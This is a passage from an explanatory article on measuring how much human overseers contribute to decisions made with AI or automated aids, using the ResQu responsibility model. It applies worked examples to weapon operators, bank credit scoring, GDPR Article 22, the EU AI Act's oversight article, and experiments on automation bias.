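In Saad and Meyer's dynamic model, the probabilities can change, unlike in the static model. They derive the person's causal responsibility from the strength of the aid's influence. They found that this responsibility was sensitive to changes in the person's detection ability, for example through fatigue, and call this a "Responsibility Cliff".

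The static formulas can illustrate why such a cliff might exist. This table again uses the better light and 40 percent defects, and assumes that the user always knows their current sensitivity and chooses the best cutoffs for it. The figures do not come from Saad and Meyer's model.

| User's current d'H | Cases in which the light decides the action | User's theoretical share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 52% |
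| 2.3 | 36% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 92% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 2% |

The table, read from top to bottom, describes a user who is getting tired. The drop from 3 to 2.3 hardly changes the theoretical share, but the drop from 2.3 to 1 cuts it to about a quarter. A factory that measured its inspectors' shares early in the day could therefore misjudge the shares on the late shift.

Read from bottom to top, it describes someone whose view is improving, like the ship's officer. An aid's warning would determine most of the officer's early actions, but few of those taken once the view was clear. How much the officer contributes can therefore depend on when they have to decide, even if the aid and the officer's authority stay the same.

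A tired user may not notice the change, however. Suppose fatigue lowers the more accurate inspector's d' from 2.3 to 1, but she keeps her old cutoffs of 10.3 and 12.0 centimetres. By a new calculation, her measured share would rise from 47 to about 80 percent, while the ideal share at her reduced ability is 12 percent. She would get 78 percent of the items right, compared with 93 percent when she was fresh and 87 percent if she copied the light. A manager who watched only the measured share would think she had become more involved in the work, when she was actually making more mistakes.

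In a sequence of decisions, an early action can also affect the outcome by changing what others do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits an action's effect on an outcome that has already happened into the effect through the agents' later behavior and the effect through changes in the environment. For example, if an AI made an early wrong turn and the commute ran late, an investigator could use this method to separate the delay caused by the slow street the car ended up on from any delay caused by changes in the driver's later choices.

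The way an organization presents an aid can also change how much the user contributes. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted an earlier model to include this effect and tested it in a signal detection experiment with 400 participants. People who supervised an aid that made the decisions tended to contribute less to the outcome than people whom the aid only advised. The adapted model's predictions generally matched participants' behavior. The original ResQu calculation has no term for how a job is described, so it would miss any part of this difference that came from the description alone.

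## What the model says about rules that require human oversight

Laws and policies on human oversight mostly require somebody to approve what a machine proposes, or to watch it and be able to stop it. Douer and Meyer argue that giving a person such a role guarantees very little, because the person can have full authority over every decision and still hardly affect the outcomes. They write that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile".

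### A weapon that classifies targets

Their main example is the weapon system described earlier, which classifies entities as targets or noise. Once the operator decides to attack, the system carries out the remaining steps, such as locking on and firing a missile. The operator makes the final decision and can stop an attack that the system proposes or order one that it doesn't.

Suppose the operator has a d' of 1, the weapon system has a d' of 3, and one entity in five is a target. In a new calculation using the model's formulas, the system classifies about 2,030 of every 10,000 entities as targets. An operator who uses the best cutoffs vetoes about 15 of those attacks, ten of them correctly, and orders about three that the system didn't propose. His theoretical share of responsibility is 2 percent, although he authorizes more than 2,000 attacks.

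According to Douer and Meyer, a weapon of this kind would have complied with the US and British policies of the time. They worry that its operator may become a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow for a person who bears the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails. The operator may also lose interest in the work, or interfere more than he should to feel involved, as the less accurate students perhaps did.

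They propose using the share to measure how meaningful a person's involvement is. Their premise is that meaningful control requires at least some causal responsibility for the outcomes, so a share of zero would rule it out. They don't say how large a share would be enough, and even a high share couldn't establish meaningful control by itself, since the coin-tossing inspector has a share of 100 percent.

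### Approving attacks and vetoing them

With a human *in the loop*, an attack that the system proposes goes ahead only if the operator authorizes it. With a human *on the loop*, it goes ahead unless he aborts it. The operator's share of responsibility in the model is the same in both arrangements, because in each he sees the same classification, adds his own observation and chooses whether to attack. The arrangements differ only in which choice requires him to act, and the formula includes only the classification and the final choice. The result is correct for an operator who always decides in time.

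Douer and Meyer say that it holds when one neglects "temporal aspects", and a small addition to the example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that the system classifies one entity in five as a target. When the operator has time to decide, he vetoes one in ten of the proposed attacks, and he never orders any others. But in one case in five, at random, he is too slow or is looking at another screen. New calculations give these figures:

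| Arrangement | Attacks carried out per 1,000 proposed | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, if he always decides in time | 900 | 14% |
| In the loop, one decision in five missed | 720 | 29% |
| On the loop, one decision in five missed | 920 | 12% |

In the first arrangement, the same lapses cancel 180 attacks that he would have approved, and in the second they let through 20 that he would have vetoed. Cancelling attacks could be more dangerous if the weapon is protecting a ship from missiles, while allowing extra ones could be worse if there are civilians nearby. His share doubles when the system needs his approval, but only because the formula counts his inattention toward it, just as it counts the inspector's misclicks toward hers.

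The two arrangements probably also affect how attentive the operator is. An operator who has to approve each attack must respond to it, though approving can become a habit, whereas one with a veto can stop watching without anyone noticing. The lower contribution of supervisors in Saad and Meyer's 2025 experiment is consistent with this. The equality of the two shares applies to ideal users with enough time, so it is a poor guide for choosing between the arrangements.

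### What the rules require

When Douer and Meyer wrote, the US directive on autonomous weapons required designs that allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human share of responsibility of 2 percent would not have breached this rule, because "appropriate" sets no minimum and a design can allow judgment that seldom changes anything. Under the same directive, weapons that a person merely supervises could select and attack targets only in local defense, such as protecting bases and ships. The table above gives a reason for this restriction, since an attack proceeds if supervision lapses. Under the static model, the restriction looks arbitrary.

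Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

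The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, this definition could let a company avoid Article 22 by having a clerk copy each score onto a form.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled out one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA maintained that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost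 all cases.

The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. It would also leave the applicant without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

An average ResQu share can fail to show that a decision "draws strongly" on a score, even though the phrase may sound like a legal term for a low share. At two hypothetical banks, one applicant in five has a low score, and both banks refuse 98 percent of those applicants. The first bank approves 98 percent of everyone else, while the second examines the others closely and refuses 30 percent of them on other grounds. By the model's formula, the staff's share is 19 percent at the first bank and 74 percent at the second, although an applicant with a low score has the same 2 percent chance of approval at both.

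The uncertainty that remains after a low score, 0.14 bits at both banks, is more relevant to Article 22. Even this figure doesn't prove that the score determined the refusals, since careful staff might have reached the same conclusions from the applicants' bank statements. A wholly automated refusal can also be lawful under one of the exceptions. A low share is therefore a reason to investigate how a bank uses its scores, but it isn't a breach in itself. It is also somewhat unclear how the judgment applies to a bank that calculates its own scores and has a clerk sign the letters, because much of the reasoning concerns the gap between two separate companies.

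Article 22 may change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticized a European Commission proposal under which the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states left this change out. The UK already has a different test, which is closer to Douer and Meyer's idea. Anyone judging whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement" must consider how far it was reached by profiling, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's unofficial copy of the UK GDPR.

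Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, according to the provisions that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They must also be able to stop or override the system, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

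These duties don't apply yet. A regulation of July 2026 amended the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

The inspector with the better light would satisfy most of Article 14 despite her 12 percent share. She knows how good the light is, can see the item, and can overrule the light. The article requires that she be *able* to oversee the aid, not that she change any particular proportion of the results. But an operator who sees only the aid's output can't know when to press the stop button, so it would be hard to call his oversight effective.

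Both of them could have a share close to zero, so an inspector of AI systems would learn more from the user's own sensitivity, d'H, than from the share. Comparing theoretical and measured shares could still help with enforcement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and it discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. A measured share well below the theoretical one would be evidence of over-reliance that doesn't depend on overseers' claims about their own awareness.

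### A rare but valuable veto

The share can also be tiny when the person prevents a disaster. Suppose the weapon system proposes attacks on 2,000 of 10,000 entities. Of these, 1,800 are real targets, 199 are harmless objects such as decoys, and one is a passenger plane. A correct attack earns 1 point, an ordinary mistake loses 1 point, and shooting down the plane loses 5,000. The operator has a list of civilian flights that the system lacks. He vetoes the attack on the plane, mistakenly vetoes one attack on a real target, and otherwise accepts the system's proposals.

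| What the operator does | Share | Total points | Gain over the system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | −3,399 | 0 |
| Vetoes the plane and one real target | 0.3% | 1,600 | 4,999 |
| Vetoes two proposed attacks at random | 0.3% | −3,396 | 3 |
| Vetoes the plane and 199 others at random | 14% | 1,442 | 4,841 |

A designer who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the operator in the second row served no real purpose. The inspector's ideal share is about 40 times as large, but she adds only seven points per 1,000 items. The last operator in the table has a much larger share than the second because he cancels many good attacks.

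The two-cutoff version of the model can't represent this case, because it assigns the same penalty to every false alarm. The general formula could describe the operator's behavior but would still give him 0.3 percent of the responsibility, because entropy doesn't measure what an outcome is worth. Whether to keep him should depend on the expected payoff with and without him. Even if he recognized the plane only one time in ten, and still made his one mistake, he would add 499 points on average.

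This is the best argument against treating a low share of responsibility as proof that oversight is meaningless, but it depends on the operator having the flight list. An operator with only the system's information would have little chance of picking out the one attack in 2,000 that mattered.

### Oversight for other reasons

People also want oversight for reasons unrelated to the number of errors. Someone whom a bank has refused may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision. If the refusal was correct, a conscientious reviewer will uphold it. The reviewer's share of responsibility, calculated from many such reviews, could be zero even though each customer got a hearing. An organization also needs somebody who can explain its decisions and answer for them, which is part of role responsibility. Some people also think that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a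 person, however accurate it is. The ResQu model provides no evidence for or against that view.

These purposes don't justify every nominal role. A hearing is useless if the reviewer isn't allowed to reverse the decision, and making an official answerable is useless if they can't find out why the system did what it did. The role matters only if the person would change the result when given a good reason, which the share can't show because it measures only how often the result changed.

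A low share may also mean that the aid is good. If the law set a minimum share, an employer could meet it by buying a worse aid or hiring careless staff. Such a minimum would be a bad use of Douer and Meyer's measure, and they don't propose one.

### Whether people check

Few experiments have tested how accuracy changes when a person can correct a machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles and chose whether to take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that were almost identical across the two sources. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

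People who could adjust the model's predictions did so 63 percent of the time, so they were not simply approving them. Their predictions missed the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when nobody could intervene, a small but statistically significant difference. They were also more confident in their predictions and more willing to choose the model over the human.

Participants changed 64 percent of the better recommendations but only 60 percent of the worst ones, and made smaller changes to the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". They did fail, but they saw only the profile that the model used. A recommendation was far off mainly when a student had done surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would have revealed this. The experiment is good evidence that authority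 without independent information doesn't improve decisions, but weaker evidence about an operator who has that information, for example from a flight list.

Another common hope is that telling people they are responsible will make them check more carefully. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. They chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers had planted three mistakes in each set of ratings, which participants could find only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

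One group got basic instructions. A second group also read that systems like this one make errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. A third group read about Article 22 of the GDPR, which their instructions said obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment. The instructions also said that they were responsible for the selection and would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

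The third group felt more responsible than the first, rating the feeling at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.6, but didn't check more, whereas the group that had read about errors did. Participants who opened more pages and spent longer on them generally chose better applicants, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though more diligent people may simply have been better at the task. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect of responsibility.

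Earlier studies found more benefit from assigning responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulator study in which people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more. Responsibility for a measurable result may work better than a reminder of a legal duty. They also cite a study in which people did better after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to verify the system. This gives some support to the AI Act's awareness requirement, at least if the training covers the particular system's errors. There is much less evidence for a general notice that "you are responsible for the final decision."

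### When the predicted share is near zero

If the calculation shows that the user will contribute almost nothing, it usually helps most to give the user information that the aid doesn't have. In the weapon example, raising the operator's d' from 1 to 2 would raise his share from 2 to 23 percent. The flight list would help more, because it covers the mistakes that matter most, and it would cost less. A second display of the aid's sensor data would help much less, since the operator's errors would then overlap with the aid's.

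Designers can also divide the cases by type. Suppose the weapon has a d' of 3 for vehicles and 0.6 for small boats, while the operator has a d' of 1 for both. The operator's theoretical share of the responsibility would be 2 percent for vehicles and 93 percent for boats. It would make sense for the operator to spend nearly all his time on the boats, provided that the designers know in advance which cases the system handles badly and that those cases don't change.

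Changing the aid's criterion is the easiest way to raise the human's share of responsibility, but usually the worst. In the inspector's case, a light that was red most of the time gave her much more work and reduced the factory's earnings. A change is justified only if the new criterion reflects the real cost of errors better than the old one.

Another choice is to give up oversight that is only nominal. Douer and Meyer think society will have to choose between removing people from the loop and limiting automation, because a compromise may keep people there "to simply fulfill regulatory requirements". Without its inspector, the factory would lose her seven points but save her wages. If a bank removed its clerk, its refusals would clearly be automated decisions, so it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the bank could not drop human oversight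 of high-risk systems at all.

The bank could still move its staff from approving every decision to hearing complaints. Suppose 50 of 1,000 automatic refusals are wrong, and 40 percent of the wrongly refused applicants complain but only 5 percent of the correctly refused do. The staff would then review about 68 cases instead of 1,000, and about 30 percent of those refusals would be wrong instead of 5 percent. The applicants would also bring information that the system never had. But 30 wrongly refused applicants would never complain, so the bank would also have to check a random sample of the refusals nobody complained about.

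The last option is to leave the system unchanged and change who is liable when it fails. An employer chooses the aid, its criterion and how many seconds the operator gets, and these choices largely determine the operator's share of responsibility. When that share is 2 percent, it is hard to justify holding the operator liable for all the mistakes that follow. Douer and Meyer hope that their measure will expose such cases and perhaps change how the law treats them.

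A court or employer would have to use the theoretical share for this, though, not the measured one. If a lower measured share reduced an operator's liability, he would be safest approving everything, including the attack on the passenger plane.
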